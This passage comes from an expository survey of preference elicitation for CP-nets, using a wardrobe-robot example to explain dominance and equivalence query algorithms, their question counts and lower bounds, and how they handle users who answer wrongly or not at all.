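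But pointing it out has a drawback. *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* reports interviews with Australian adults who answered similar questions with colour coding. Some participants skipped any attribute with the same colour in both options ("I don't need to read that"), even when the options differed in duration. A shared health problem matters more to someone who has to live with it for longer. Susan could make the same mistake. Her preference between shirts depends on the jacket and pants, which stay the same in a swap. If she looks only at the shirts, she will report her usual preference, and the robot will not discover that the shirt has parents. Jonker and colleagues could not easily have noticed this effect, because they designed their questions for a model in which each attribute counts the same regardless of the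 others.

One remedy is to state the shared values separately. The survey in *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment* describes treatments by eight attributes. Each question includes five of them, and the other three are listed above it, with the same values for every treatment. The robot could likewise tell Susan that she is wearing a black jacket and white pants, and then ask about the shirt.

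### What swaps leave out

In the Dutch health survey, swaps would have been almost useless because nearly everyone prefers mild pain to severe pain if nothing else changes. The researchers wanted to know how much pain people would accept in return for benefits such as better mobility, and they could only learn this from questions where each option is better in some way. The diabetes survey includes one question where a single treatment is best on every attribute, but only to check that people are paying attention.

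Susan's swaps are more informative because neither red nor white shirts are obviously better. But she never has to give up one thing for another, such as her preferred jacket for her preferred pants. Real choices often involve such trade-offs, since two flights on sale rarely differ only in the seat.

Guerin and colleagues allow arbitrary pairs because they believe this "better reflects the rich environment in which human decisions are often made". To learn about one attribute of a guitar, such as colour, their program draws two guitars at random, requiring only that they differ in colour. With ten two-valued attributes, the guitars differ in 5.5 attributes on average. In the version that worked slightly better, the two guitars must also agree on every attribute whose parents the program has already settled. The questions therefore become simpler as the program learns, and any question about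 the last unsettled attribute is a swap.

Guerin and colleagues ran their tests with simulated customers, not people. They generated random CP-nets, had a simulated customer answer according to each one, and compared the learned CP-net with the original on pairs that the original could rank. The table gives averages over 30 trials for CP-nets with as many arrows as attributes. In these trials, the program collected at least ten relevant comparisons before deciding on an attribute's parents.

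| Attributes | Same preference as the original | Opposite preference | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 1% | 0% |
| 6 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 8 | 77% | 3% | 20% |
| 10 | 65% | 2% | 33% |
| 12 | 65% | 2% | 34% |

The learned CP-nets were rarely wrong, but the larger ones often could not rank a pair. Asking more questions did not always help. With twelve attributes, raising the minimum number of comparisons from ten to twenty lowered agreement from 65% to 42%. Guerin and colleagues suspect that the program overfitted, matching its model too closely to the pairs it had asked about. The model reversed slightly fewer preferences, though, so nearly all of the loss came from pairs it could no longer rank.

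The simulations show that a program can learn from pairs with many differences, but they don't show that such pairs are better than swaps, because no version of the program asked only about swaps. They also leave out the main drawback of pairs with many differences, which is that people compare them less reliably, as the Dutch experiment suggests. The simulated customer compares guitars that differ in six ways as reliably as guitars that differ in one.

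The main benefit is missing too, because the simulated customer's CP-net has no rules about trade-offs and so leaves many random pairs unordered. If no attribute has a parent, one guitar dominates another only if it is better on every attribute where they differ. Among random pairs that differ on five attributes, this is true of one in sixteen. A real customer might have a preference in many of the other fifteen, but the learned CP-net could not represent it.

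The best pairs to ask about therefore depend on the model the program is trying to learn. For a CP-net, swaps are enough. Learning a model that records which attributes matter more also requires questions about trade-offs. In the simplest of these, the outcomes differ on two attributes and each is better on one. Pairs in the easier versions of the Dutch survey also had two differences.

A survey can also ask about larger trade-offs without listing every difference. *The Fold-in, Fold-out Design for DCE Choice Tasks* describes patients with a lung disease by 15 attributes in several groups. Each question "folds in" some groups, giving all the attributes in a group the same level and describing them with one phrase, such as "moderately" limited. People can then weigh one group against another, but the questions don't cover patients whose limitations vary within a folded group.

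### Outcomes that do not exist

A program that builds its own questions can ask about outcomes that nobody could choose. This isn't a problem for Susan's wardrobe, because any coat goes over any shirt, but it can be when the robot books her flights. The algorithm mixes values from different flights to find out what her preferences depend on, so it may ask about a direct night flight in business class on an airline that sells no such ticket, though Susan can at least imagine that flight.

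In other domains, people cannot make sense of the question at all. The best-known case comes from early research on neural networks. Baum had proposed a way to train them with membership queries, which Baum and Lang describe as searching between a positive and a negative example for the boundary that separates them. In 1992 they tried it on handwritten characters. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) reports that many of the images the program constructed were blends of real characters with no recognisable character in them, so there was no right answer to which character they showed.

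Freund and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing questions from real examples instead of constructing them. Their program draws an example at random, then randomly picks two of the hypotheses that fit all the answers so far. It asks about the example if the two hypotheses predict different answers and skips it otherwise. It stops after a long enough run of skipped examples. They prove that, for some kinds of learning problem, the error falls exponentially with the number of questions if every answer is correct.

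Drawing on real examples also helps a program avoid questions that rule out many hypotheses without improving its predictions. Freund and colleagues show that this problem can arise when a program constructs whichever question it expects to rule out the most hypotheses. Suppose it has to find two unknown numbers between 0 and 1. A well-chosen question about either number rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so the program could keep halving them by asking only about the first number, and its guess about the second would never improve. Similarly, a robot could rule out many CP-nets by asking about coats that Susan never wears, without getting better at choosing her outfits.

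For preferences, the equivalent is to ask only about pairs of products that are actually on sale. But few of those pairs will be swaps. If a shop's 50 guitars were chosen at random from the 1,024 possible with ten two-valued attributes, only about 12 of their 1,225 pairs would differ in exactly one attribute. A program limited to real guitars will therefore mostly have to ask about several differences at once. To ask only about swaps, it would mostly have to describe guitars that the shop doesn't sell.

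A compromise is to construct outcomes but rule out the impossible ones. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) uses constructive preference elicitation, in which the program generates both options by solving an optimisation problem, so that each satisfies a given list of constraints. The user picks one or indicates no preference. This works if someone can write the constraints down, which is easy for an airline's timetable but not for what makes an image look like a letter.

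Jonker and colleagues warn that ruling out too many combinations makes a survey much less informative and can leave some preferences impossible to estimate, however many people take part. If every red guitar in the shop is light and every gold one is heavy, a customer who chooses a red one may care about the colour or the weight, and comparing the shop's guitars won't reveal which. The program has to ask about a guitar the shop doesn't have, such as a heavy red one, to separate the two.

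## How are the answers turned into a preference model, and how many are needed?

An answer about a swap shows what Susan prefers in one context. A CP-net covers every context, so the robot must work out which attributes are parents of which others and then fill in a table for each attribute. Two main algorithms do this, and both end with exactly the right CP-net if the person's preferences fit one and every answer is correct. One uses only dominance queries, while in the other the robot waits until it makes a mistake and asks only about that mistake.

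### Two outfits with nothing in common

Alanazi and colleagues developed the algorithm that uses only dominance queries. Its simplest version learns tree-shaped CP-nets, in which each attribute has at most one parent. Susan's CP-net is not a tree, because her shirt has two parents, so suppose the robot has a second owner, Peter. His outfits have five attributes: the coat is a trench or a parka, the hat is large or small, and the jacket, pants and shirt are each black or white. Peter prefers a trench, a large hat and a black jacket, whatever else he is wearing. He wants his pants to match his jacket and his shirt to match his pants. The robot knows only that Peter's CP-net is a tree and that its tables are complete.

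The robot starts from two outfits, one with the first value of every attribute (trench, large hat, everything else black) and one with the second (parka, small hat, everything else white). It asks about each attribute twice, once with the other attributes set as in the first outfit and once with them set as in the second.

| Question | Everything else has its first value | Everything else has its second value |
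|---|---|---|
| Trench rather than parka? | yes | yes |
| Large hat rather than small? | yes | yes |
| Black jacket rather than white? | yes | yes |
| Black pants rather than white? | yes | no |
| Black shirt rather than white? | yes | no |

The two yeses about the hat prove that it has no parent. A parent would have had a different value in each question, so the questions would have tested both rows of the hat's table. Because a parent has to make a difference, those rows would disagree, and one of the answers would have been no.

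The answers about the shirt do disagree. Alanazi and colleagues call two swaps a conflict pair if they change the same attribute in different contexts and get opposite answers. A conflict pair proves that the attribute has a parent, but this one doesn't show which of the other four attributes it is, because all four changed between the two questions.

The robot finds the parent by binary search. It goes back to the first context and changes half of the candidates, the jacket and the pants, to white. Peter now prefers the white shirt. The coat and hat have not changed, so the jacket or the pants must be responsible. The robot then changes the pants back to black and leaves the jacket white. Peter prefers the black shirt again, so the jacket makes no difference and the parent is the pants. Two questions are enough for four candidates, and each doubling of the number of candidates adds one question.

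A similar search shows that the jacket is the parent of the pants. The robot then needs no more questions to fill in the tables, because the first ten answers already contain both rows of each table. It has asked 14 questions in total, while Peter's wardrobe has 80 swaps.

### How many questions a tree needs

A tree with 16 attributes has at most 15 arrows, so the upper bound given earlier, 2n + e log₂ n questions for n two-valued attributes and e arrows, is 32 + 60 = 92 questions. Asking about every swap would take 16 × 2¹⁵ = 524,288 questions. At ten seconds an answer, a person would need about a quarter of an hour for the 92 questions and about two months for all the swaps. The bound doubles if the tables may be incomplete.

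Attributes with more values require more questions. If each attribute has four values, the robot needs four contexts instead of two, so that a parent takes each of its values once, and it has to sort the four values in each context. Sorting four values takes up to five questions, so each attribute needs up to 20 questions instead of two. For 16 attributes and 15 arrows, the total rises from 92 to 380.

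The teaching dimension gives a minimum of 2n = 32 answers, but this assumes a teacher who already knows the CP-net and can pick the most informative ones. The robot has to find the parents first, so this minimum doesn't settle whether a better algorithm could manage with far fewer than 92.

Counting the candidates gives a higher minimum. By Cayley's formula, there are (n + 1)ⁿ⁻¹ ways to draw the arrows of a tree-shaped CP-net. Each attribute then has two possible tables, so there are 2ⁿ(n + 1)ⁿ⁻¹ complete CP-nets. That gives the twelve counted earlier for two attributes, and about 1.9 × 10²³ for 16. In the worst case, each answer eliminates at most half of the remaining candidates, so with 16 attributes the robot needs at least 78 questions, whichever pairs it asks about. Alanazi and colleagues leave open whether their algorithms would be more efficient if they could ask about pairs other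 than swaps. For trees with 16 attributes, this could save at most 14 questions in the worst case.

### More than one parent

The tree algorithm gets Susan's shirt preference wrong. She prefers the red shirt both when everything else is black and when everything else is white, because her jacket and pants match in both cases. The robot would conclude that her shirt preference has no parents, and it would ask no further question that could reveal the mistake.

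The two opposite contexts contain only two of the four combinations of jacket and pants. For CP-nets in which an attribute may have up to k parents, Alanazi and colleagues replace them with a larger collection, a universal set, in which any k attributes take all their possible combinations of values. Suppose that Susan's outfits have just four attributes (hat, jacket, pants and shirt) and that the robot allows for two parents. Four contexts are then enough for the shirt:

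| Hat | Jacket | Pants | Shirt Susan prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | black | black | red |
| large | white | white | red |
| small | black | white | white |
| small | white | black | white |

Any two of the first three columns contain all four combinations of values. The answers differ, so the shirt has a parent. But they are misleading because they would fit someone who wears red shirts with large hats and white shirts with small ones, so the robot still has to search for the parent.

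The robot compares the first row with the third. They differ in the hat and the pants, so it changes only the hat and asks which shirt Susan prefers with a small hat, a black jacket and black pants. She prefers red, as she did with the large hat, so the pants must be a parent. The robot then compares the two rows with black pants. One answer is red and the other white, so there must be a second parent, either the hat or the jacket. Changing the hat from large to small made no difference with a black jacket and black pants, so the second parent is the jacket. The robot has now found two parents, the most it allowed for, and the four rows fill in the shirt's table.

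The universal set has to grow with the number of attributes, but slowly. For two parents, one can be built by hand. If 15 attributes are numbered from 1 to 15 in four-digit binary, each digit defines a context in which the attributes with a 1 in that position have their second value and the others have their first. The set consists of these four contexts, their opposites, and the two contexts in which all attributes have their first value or all have their second. Any two attributes' numbers differ in at least one digit, so the context for that digit and its opposite supply the two mixed combinations of their values. The last two contexts supply the other two combinations. Ten contexts are therefore enough for 15 attributes, and each doubling of the number of attributes adds two.

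For 16 attributes, that makes 160 questions. An acyclic CP-net with at most two parents per attribute has at most 29 arrows, and finding each arrow takes at most four more questions, so the total is at most 276 questions.

The number of questions depends much more on the number of parents, k, than on the number of attributes, n. Since k two-valued parents have 2ᵏ combinations, the universal set needs at least 2ᵏ contexts. Alanazi and colleagues cite results showing that its smallest possible size is between the orders of 2ᵏ log n and k2ᵏ log n. The algorithm uses one such set for each attribute, plus about log₂ n questions for each arrow. According to the same paper, the best earlier bound for dominance queries alone grew with nᵏ⁺¹, or n³ for two parents.

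Alanazi and colleagues take the moderate growth with n as a sign that the method is feasible in practice, but that depends on who is answering. With 800 attributes and up to three parents each, no method that relies on swap questions can guarantee success with fewer than 800 × 8 = 6,400 of them. A person who takes ten seconds per question would need nearly 18 hours to answer that many.

If the robot sets no limit on the number of parents, it may have to ask about every swap. The worst case is a person with very simple preferences. With three attributes there are 12 swaps. If someone's preference for the second attribute depends on the first, and their preference for the third depends on both of the others, their CP-net has seven rules. Seven well-chosen answers distinguish it from all other CP-nets, because conflict pairs prove that the dependencies exist and the ban on cycles rules out any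 others. If someone has three unconditional preferences, all 12 answers are necessary, because any swap left out could be the one exception. Limiting the number of parents therefore saves many questions, but the robot has to assume the limit. The answers it collects may never show that the limit was too low, as happened with Susan's shirt in the tree algorithm.

### Learning from corrections

Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm does not require a limit on the number of parents or complete tables, and it does not ask about attributes that make no difference to the user. It starts with an empty CP-net and asks equivalence queries. To ask one, the robot dresses Susan and sees whether she changes anything. Each counterexample adds a rule, reveals a missing parent, or does both. The robot stores each rule with the outfit it learned the rule from.

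Suppose the robot has learned only that Susan prefers black jackets. One evening the white pants are in the wash, so it lays out a black jacket, black pants and a white shirt. It has no rule about shirts yet. Susan changes the shirt to red. The robot adds an unconditional rule that she prefers red shirts to white ones, and stores the outfit. Before the next ceremony, the black pants are in the wash. The robot lays out a black jacket, white pants and a red shirt, and Susan changes the shirt to white.

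This contradicts the new rule, so the shirt must have a parent whose value differs between the two evenings. The stored outfit and the new one form a conflict pair, which the robot has obtained without asking a question. The next morning it looks for the parent by binary search. It takes the coat, hat and jacket from the first evening and the pants and shoes from the second, and asks whether Susan prefers a red shirt to a white one with these. She says no, consistent with her choice on the second evening, so none of the coat, hat and jacket is the parent. The robot asks again with the pants from the first evening too, leaving only the shoes from the second, and Susan says yes. Only the pants changed between the two questions, so they are the parent. The robot replaces its rule with two: red is preferred with black pants, and white with white pants.

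The CP-net is still wrong, because both evenings had a black jacket. If the black jacket is unavailable one day, the robot will combine a white jacket and black pants with a red shirt, and Susan will correct it. The robot then needs three more questions to identify the jacket as the second parent, and it uses the stored outfits to add the right jacket to each of the older rules. The table's row for a white jacket and white pants is still empty. The robot will fill it only if it guesses the wrong shirt and Susan corrects it.

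Koriche and Zanuttini define the size of a CP-net, |N|, as its number of rules plus its number of arrows. Every counterexample adds at least one rule or arrow that belongs in Susan's CP-net, so the algorithm needs at most |N| + 1 equivalence queries, including the last one, which is answered "yes". It also needs at most e⌈log₂ n⌉ dominance queries, where e is the number of arrows, n is the number of attributes and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Susan's CP-net has six rules and two arrows, so the limits are nine equivalence queries and six dominance queries. If the robot described her clothes with 1,000 attributes, most of them irrelevant, the limit on equivalence queries would still be nine and the limit on dominance queries would rise only to 20. Learning theorists call such an algorithm attribute-efficient.

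In this algorithm, each correction must be a swap. For trees, Koriche and Zanuttini give a second algorithm that can use corrections with any number of differences. In their example, a robot helps Susan book flights. It lists three, with a night flight in economy class at the top, but she books a day flight in business class, which differs in both class and departure time. After she returns from the conference, the robot asks four questions about class. It uses two opposite contexts, as in Peter's case, but asks in both directions. Three more questions show that her preferred class depends on the departure time. Another seven show that her preferred departure time depends on how long before the conference she leaves, for which the robot already has a table. After these 14 questions, all from one booking, the robot has completed two tables.

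### Lower bounds when both kinds of query are allowed

The minimum of 78 questions for a tree with 16 attributes applies only to yes-or-no answers. A counterexample can convey more than one bit, so methods that use equivalence queries need a different lower bound. Koriche and Zanuttini use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of questions for which every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers fits some candidate.

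With two attributes, jacket and shirt, there are four swaps. Three of them are changing the jacket while the shirt is red, changing the jacket while the shirt is white, and changing the shirt while the jacket is black. The answers to these three can form all eight patterns, because the two jacket answers may agree or differ and either shirt may be preferred. When the fourth swap is added, changing the shirt while the jacket is white, some patterns are impossible. If the two jacket answers differ and the two shirt answers also differ, each attribute is a parent of the other, which an acyclic CP-net doesn't allow. The VC dimension is therefore three. Alanazi and colleagues prove that for n two-valued attributes with no limit on parents, the VC dimension is exactly 2ⁿ − 1.

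Auer and Long proved a general theorem that any method needs at least log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, times the VC dimension in equivalence and membership queries combined. This bound is often weak. For trees with 16 attributes, Alanazi and colleagues show that the VC dimension is at least 31, which guarantees only that at least 13 queries are needed.

Koriche and Zanuttini's construction shows why the search for a parent can't be much faster. It uses three contexts for a question about shirts, and eight candidate parents whose values across those contexts cover all eight patterns of yes and no. Whatever Susan's three answers are, one of the candidates fits them, so no two of the answers reveal the third. With 16 candidates, the same holds for four questions. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is the logarithm in the algorithm's bound.

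They combined such blocks into a formula for the VC dimension of acyclic CP-nets with a given number of parents and arrows. Alanazi and colleagues found that the formula fails when attributes have many parents. With ten attributes, 45 arrows and up to nine parents each, it gives at least 2,465, but the true value cannot exceed 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023. The formula divides the 45 arrows into five groups of nine, as though five attributes could each have nine parents, and therefore 512 rows. In an acyclic graph of ten attributes, only one can have nine parents, because the next can have at most eight.

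Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm still works despite the error, but it may be further from optimal than they concluded. They had put the gap at a term of order e log k. By the corrected calculation, the gap in the worst case could also include a little under three fifths of the VC dimension. Still, for the largest CP-nets with a given limit on parents, any method may need at least two fifths as many queries as there are rules.

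### Why corrections alone are not enough

Koriche and Zanuttini prove that Susan's corrections, though they supply the rules, cannot in general replace the dominance queries. No algorithm that uses only equivalence queries is guaranteed to learn complete acyclic CP-nets with a number of queries that grows only polynomially. The proof uses Angluin's technique of approximate fingerprints. They describe a set of candidate CP-nets so similar that, whatever CP-net the program proposes, some counterexample rules out almost none of them.

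Suppose there are 1,024 attributes, one of which is the shirt's color. In each of their candidates, the preference between a red and a white shirt depends on ten of the other 1,023. The person prefers the red shirt if all ten have their first value, and the white shirt otherwise. The program knows all of this except which ten attributes matter, so there are about 3 × 10²³ candidates.

If the program proposes a CP-net in which the red shirt is never preferred, the counterexample is an outfit in which every attribute has its first value. Red is preferred for that outfit in every candidate CP-net, so the program can't eliminate any of them.

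If the program's CP-net does rank red above white in some context, that context can involve at most 20 attributes, because each parent doubles the length of the shirt's table and the CP-net has at most 1,024² (about a million) rules. Some outfit therefore meets the program's condition for red with at most 20 attributes at their first value. The person prefers white in this outfit unless all ten secret attributes are among those 20. Using the outfit as a counterexample eliminates only the candidates whose ten attributes are all among them. These are at most 184,756 out of 3 × 10²³ candidates, or fewer than one in a quintillion.

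Dominance queries make it easy to find the ten attributes that the shirt preference depends on. The person prefers a red shirt when every other attribute has its first value and a white one when every other attribute has its second, so a binary search between these two contexts finds one of the ten in at most ten questions. Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm needs at most 100 dominance queries to find all ten, but it also needs up to 1,045 equivalence queries because the shirt's preference table has 1,024 rows.

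That number seems excessive for a preference that fits in one sentence. Koriche and Zanuttini consider merging rows that agree, so that the program would learn the short description instead of the long table. For tables that may be incomplete, they show that this is at least as hard as learning a formula of alternatives, each a list of conditions, from the same two kinds of query. Learning such formulas was a long-standing open problem in 2010.

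The proof about the lock assumes that whoever supplies the counterexamples chooses the least helpful ones. Susan has no reason to do that, and her corrections may well teach the robot faster. But a program that only makes suggestions and gets corrected can't guarantee a reasonable limit on its mistakes. Trees have the same problem if the corrections can involve several differences at once. Koriche and Zanuttini show this with a chain of attributes in an unknown order, each the parent of the next. With 20 attributes, some counterexamples eliminate only one in 184,756 of the possible orders.

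Counterexamples alone are enough to learn a plain ranking. In *Sorting from Counterexamples* (2026), the program proposes complete rankings, and if all the counterexamples are truthful, the number of proposals it needs grows as N log N for N items, the same rate as sorting by direct comparison. This is efficient for a list of 50 guitars, but 20 two-valued attributes produce more than a million outcomes. The method is therefore no help with a CP-net, which is designed to avoid listing the outcomes.

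### Can a person answer an equivalence query?

Alanazi and colleagues object to equivalence queries on practical grounds, arguing that users of an online shop can't be expected to understand and check a CP-net. In the only real uses they know of, another program gives the answer, for example when a learner guesses what a piece of software does and a verification tool checks the guess.

In Koriche and Zanuttini's approach, a program can test its model without showing the user a CP-net. It can search a file of recorded choices for one that contradicts the model, or watch what the user does, as Susan's robot does. They point out that the number of mistakes will never exceed the worst-case number of equivalence queries, so Susan's robot needs at most eight corrections before it has her preferences right.

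Alanazi and colleagues also object to having a system learn by watching its user. Such a system would have to keep predicting her preference between arbitrary pairs of products, and they see no reasonable application for that, because a shop wants to find the best product for her. Susan's robot is a partial counterexample. It does try to find the best outfit, but when Susan changes one item, the original and changed outfits form the kind of pair the algorithm needs.

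But observing her differs from asking a true equivalence query. She only sees outfits that the robot ranks best. If it has a wrong rule for shirts with a white jacket and white pants, and something black is always clean, it will never discover the mistake. The mistake will do no harm, but the robot has not identified her preferences exactly and can't tell when it has finished. Her silence is also weak evidence, because in Koriche and Zanuttini's story Susan is late and has no time to inspect every aspect of the outfit, so she may leave in one she would otherwise have changed. And when she books the second flight on a list, the robot records that she prefers it to the first, although she may have found the two incomparable and had to take one.

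These are good reasons to distrust the guarantee of exact identification, but weaker reasons to ignore corrections, because learning without them takes many more queries. The clearest case is a person with no preferences, whose CP-net is empty and has size 0. Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm proposes the empty CP-net, the person confirms it, and the algorithm stops. A robot that can ask only dominance queries has to ask about every attribute before it can conclude that she has no preferences. The table compares the two algorithms for tree-shaped CP-nets with 1,000 two-valued attributes and possibly incomplete preference tables.

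| Person | Dominance queries only | Both kinds of query |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences | 4,000 dominance queries | 1 equivalence query |
| Ten relevant attributes, nine arrows | at most about 4,180 dominance queries | at most 130 dominance and 11 equivalence queries |

Alanazi and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs many questions and show that a better algorithm couldn't avoid this. For a person who cares about ten attributes out of 1,000, most of the 4,180 questions would be about attributes that make no difference to her. Starting with a short list of attributes that plausibly matter would reduce the number of questions far more than any improvement to the search. Using dominance queries alone is practical for a tree with 16 attributes, but not for one with the thousands that a recommender system may use.

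Showing people a model may also be more practical than Alanazi and colleagues suggest. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (2019) proposes a program that learns a model from a user's behaviour, such as a CP-net or a lexicographic preference tree, draws it for her, and revises it in response to her comments until she decides to stop. This is close to a literal equivalence query, except that her comment need not be a pair of outcomes on which the model is wrong. She could say that hats don't matter to her. That would save the robot four questions, and no single dominance query could establish it.

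Other recent work learns preferences without asking questions. In a 2024 paper also called *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, Gimenez and Mengin learn a CP-net from records of what people chose. They use the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. An extra arrow is therefore worth adding only if it shortens the description of the choices by more than it lengthens the description of the model. The method is intended for configurators, programs that help a customer specify a product step by step and can suggest how to complete it. Gimenez and Mengin tested it on a car maker's sales history. They also proved that the learning task is NP-complete, so the computation may be slow even though customers don't have to answer anything. The program also can't choose what it learns about. If nobody bought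 a red car with beige seats, it can't ask whether anyone would have preferred one.

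## What happens when the user cannot answer or answers wrongly?

The algorithms described so far work only if every answer is correct. One wrong answer can spoil much more than the table entry it concerns, because the robot also uses the answers to decide which attributes are parents.

In the earlier example with four attributes, the robot asked about Susan's shirt in four contexts. She preferred red in the two with a large hat, where her jacket and pants matched, and white in the two with a small hat, where they differed. The robot then asks which shirt she prefers with a small hat, a black jacket and black pants. The correct answer is red, which would lead the robot to identify the pants and then the jacket as parents. Suppose Susan misreads the question and says white. Only the hat differs from the first context, where she chose red, so the robot concludes that the hat is a parent and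 sorts her answers by hat. Both answers with a large hat are red and all three with a small hat are white, so the robot stops searching. It has missed both real parents, and its rule is right for only four of the eight combinations of hat, jacket and pants, which is no better than guessing.

An error can also make the robot record a dependence that doesn't exist. Suppose Peter prefers a large hat whatever else he is wearing, but gets the second of the two questions about hats wrong. The robot takes his answers for a conflict pair and looks for a parent. Peter answers the rest correctly, preferring the large hat when the pants and shirt change and again when the jacket changes. Only the coat is left, so the robot records that his preference in hats depends on his coat. If his one mistake is about shirts instead, he may give the same answer in both contexts, and the robot will never look for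 the shirt's parent.

### Two kinds of unreliable answer

Alanazi and colleagues study two models of an imperfect user. In both, an adversary chooses a fixed set of bad pairs in advance to make learning as hard as possible. When the robot asks about a bad pair, a limited oracle says "I don't know" and a malicious oracle gives the wrong answer. Both answer correctly about all other pairs. The robot doesn't know which pairs are bad or how many there are.

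The limited oracle represents a user who ignores some questions or doesn't know the products well enough to choose. The malicious oracle represents a user who answers some questions wrongly, either by misunderstanding them or on purpose out of annoyance.

Both oracles are persistent: they give the same answer every time the robot asks about the same pair, so repeating a question is useless. Reversing the question doesn't help either, because the analysis counts each swap only once, whichever outcome comes first. Alanazi and colleagues concede that persistence may seem unrealistic, but point out that in practice it amounts to never asking the same question twice, and a system may want to avoid repetition anyway because it annoys people.

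The analysis covers only complete CP-nets with two-valued attributes, so the user has a preference about every swap even if she can't report it. The robot therefore learns nothing about the pair when she answers "I don't know."

Missing answers are easier to handle than wrong ones. Any method that works with a malicious oracle, which may answer wrongly, also works with a limited one, which may say "I don't know". The robot can replace each "I don't know" with a guess, and at worst all the guesses are wrong.

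### How few bad pairs can defeat every method

Suppose there are n attributes, each with at most k parents. Alanazi and colleagues prove that 2ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ badly placed pairs are enough to make exact identification impossible, even if the user leaves them unanswered rather than answering wrongly.

This is because one row of a table with k parents covers that many swaps. Suppose there are ten attributes and a customer's preferred shirt depends only on the coat. She prefers a red shirt with a trench and a white one with a parka. The parka row covers every swap of shirts in which the coat is a parka. The other eight attributes can each take two values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such swaps. If she says "I don't know" to all of them, her remaining answers are equally consistent with preferring red shirts with any coat, so the robot can't find out whether the shirt has a parent, however many questions it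 asks.

These 256 swaps are only 5% of the 5,120, but they are all in the same place. This can happen without an adversary, since someone who has never worn a parka might well say "I don't know" to every question that includes one.

A malicious oracle, which gives wrong answers, needs only half as many bad pairs to keep the robot from learning a preference. Suppose the customer answers red for 128 of the parka swaps and white for the other 128. She may prefer white and have answered the first 128 wrongly, or prefer red and have answered the other 128 wrongly, and the robot cannot tell which.

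The number of unanswered queries needed falls quickly as attributes have more parents. With ten attributes and up to three parents each, 64 are enough. If an attribute may depend on all the others, k is n − 1 and one is enough, because each row of the table then covers just one swap. The swap Susan leaves unanswered could be the one exception to her usual preference, and her other answers would not reveal it.

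### Asking in neighbouring contexts

A few bad pairs in the wrong place can make any method fail, so Alanazi and colleagues assume that the bad pairs are "reasonably spread out", without directly limiting their number. The robot can then check an answer by asking about the same swap in neighbouring contexts, which differ from the original in exactly one attribute, and taking the majority answer.

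With ten attributes, a question about shirts has nine neighbouring contexts. If the shirt has one parent, eight of the nine leave that parent unchanged, so the true answer is the same as in the original context. The ninth changes the parent and may reverse the preference, so the vote can be eight to one even with perfect answers. The table shows the worst case, in which the bad pairs all fall among the eight useful neighbours.

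| Bad answers among the nine neighbours | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 |
| Six silences | 2 | 1 |
| Seven silences | 1 | 1 |
| Three wrong answers | 5 | 4 |
| Four wrong answers | 4 | 5 |

The method can therefore tolerate six missing answers or three wrong answers around any one swap. In general, Alanazi and colleagues prove that it works with up to n − 2 − 2k missing answers, which is six here, or ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ − k − 1 wrong answers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For ten attributes, the second formula gives two wrong answers rather than the three found by counting votes, because the theorem states a sufficient condition and its proof leaves a vote to spare. Whenever n is even, the method can tolerate one more wrong answer than the theorem guarantees.

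These limits have to hold around every swap, which is hard when there are few attributes. Peter's outfits have five attributes, so each question has four neighbours and the vote starts at three to one. A single wrong answer among the three produces a tie, so the limit is zero. Since every swap is a neighbour of some other swap, the guarantee applies only if Peter makes no mistakes. Susan's six attributes are also too few. Her shirt has two parents, so the vote starts at three to two, and one silence can produce a tie. Attributes unrelated to the shirt help here because each supplies another vote, whereas elsewhere they only add questions.

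The method can still work when the customer leaves many questions unanswered, if there are enough attributes and the silences follow the right pattern. Suppose there are ten attributes, and the customer answers a question about each one only when an even number of six particular other attributes have their second value. She is then silent about half of the 5,120 swaps, but no swap has more than six silent neighbours out of nine, so the robot can still learn her CP-net exactly. The customer who knows nothing about parkas is silent about fewer swaps. But when a shirt question includes a parka, eight of its nine neighbours do too, so she is silent about those as well. The only vote comes from the neighbour with a trench, and it is wrong if the coat is the shirt's parent.

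The assumption that bad pairs are spread out is doubtful when users don't know enough to answer, because people tend to be ignorant of particular things, such as parkas. It seems more plausible for slips of attention.

The check also requires many more questions. The robot cannot tell which of a malicious oracle's answers are wrong, so it has to hold a vote on every question, which multiplies the number of questions by up to n − 1. For a tree with 16 attributes, the limit rises from 92 questions to 1,380. At ten seconds each, that takes nearly four hours instead of about 15 minutes. With a limited oracle, the robot needs a vote only after an "I don't know", so five such answers would add at most 75 questions.

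Contexts that differ in two attributes would provide more votes but less protection per question. With ten attributes and one parent, there are 36 such contexts, 8 of which change the parent. The majority is safe with up to 19 unanswered questions (about 53%) or 9 wrong answers (25%). For the nine nearest contexts, the limits are 67% and 33%.

### Mistakes that change from one time to the next

Repeating a question helps if errors are independent, meaning that a mistake the first time doesn't change the chance of a mistake the second time. Suppose Peter answers each question wrongly with probability 20%. If the robot asks three times and takes the majority answer, the result is wrong when he makes two or three mistakes, which has probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. If it asks five times, the probability falls to 5.8%.

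That is still high for an algorithm that can't tolerate any mistakes. Learning Peter's CP-net took 14 questions, and the robot has to get all 14 right.

| Times each question is asked | Error after taking the majority | Chance that all 14 results are right | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 14 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 21% | 42 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 43% | 70 |
| 9 | 2.0% | 76% | 126 |

The robot can ask fewer questions by stopping once the majority is settled. If it repeats a question up to three times, it needs the third answer only when the first two disagree, which lowers the average to 2.3 questions.

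The robot usually doesn't know which kind of error it faces. Suppose there are ten attributes, the shirt has one parent, and 20% of answers are wrong. The errors may be fresh each time, or they may persist but fall on randomly scattered pairs instead of the worst possible ones. If the robot spends nine questions on checking one answer, the chance that it still ends up with the wrong one is as follows:

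| How the robot uses nine questions | Errors are independent each time | Errors persist on scattered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the same question | 2.0% | 20% |
| Asks in the nine neighbouring contexts | 4.7% | 4.7% |

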